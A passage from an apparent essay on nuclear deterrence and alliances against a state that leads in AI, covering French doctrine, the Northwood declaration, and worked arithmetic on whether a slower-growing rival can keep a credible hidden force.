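Like the bystander in the earlier example, rivals that stay out of the war keep growing while the leader recovers. If the leader conquers one of its four rivals and loses 25 of the original 100 units, it has 45 left and the other three have 30. Its share is still 60%.

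Gallois distrusted alliances because he thought no aggressor would believe that one country would risk destruction to protect another. This was part of his case for a French bomb. France has since moved partly away from this position. Its new policy of "forward deterrence" includes joint exercises and possible temporary deployments of its strategic forces in allied countries. But the French president alone would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the French Ministry of the Armed Forces rules out a security guarantee in the strict sense.

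In the Northwood declaration of July 2025, Britain and France agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. NATO argues that separate decision-makers complicate an attacker's calculations. If an attacker is 90% sure that each of three governments would back down, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 73% sure that all three would back down.

Superintelligent allies might make their promises more believable by letting each other inspect their commitments, and they could store one another's encrypted backups. The leader could still offer one of them a larger share to stay out. Each ally would have to judge whether the leader would keep that bargain once the others were gone.

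### Lasting leverage or a delayed defeat

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear-armed states would keep leverage over an AI leader. Like Fearon, they argue that willingness to run risks can outweigh superior strength, which limits what the leader can demand. The United States and South Korea, for example, together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but can't force it to concede on the issues it cares about most. Winter-Levy accepts that new technologies might bypass nuclear weapons, but expects the nuclear threat to cities to keep constraining leaders.

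Other writers think a nuclear arsenal would only delay defeat, because a state without comparable AI couldn't use the extra time to strengthen its forces. They consider North Korea a misleading example, because its rivals are far richer but still can't be sure of finding and stopping all its warheads.

Falling behind economically doesn't by itself stop the weaker side from deterring the leader. Suppose it starts with 10% of all resources and a force that could destroy the same amount. If its economy doubles every two years and the leader's doubles every year, its share drops to about 0.35% after ten years. The original force could now destroy only 0.01% of the total, so the leader would gain more from conquest than it lost. But if the force had grown as fast as its owner's economy, it could destroy 0.35%, as much as the leader would gain. The weaker side can therefore grow more slowly than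 the leader, but it must keep its weapons hidden and able to get through the leader's defenses. Without AI close to the leader's, it would probably lose that ability before its force became too small.
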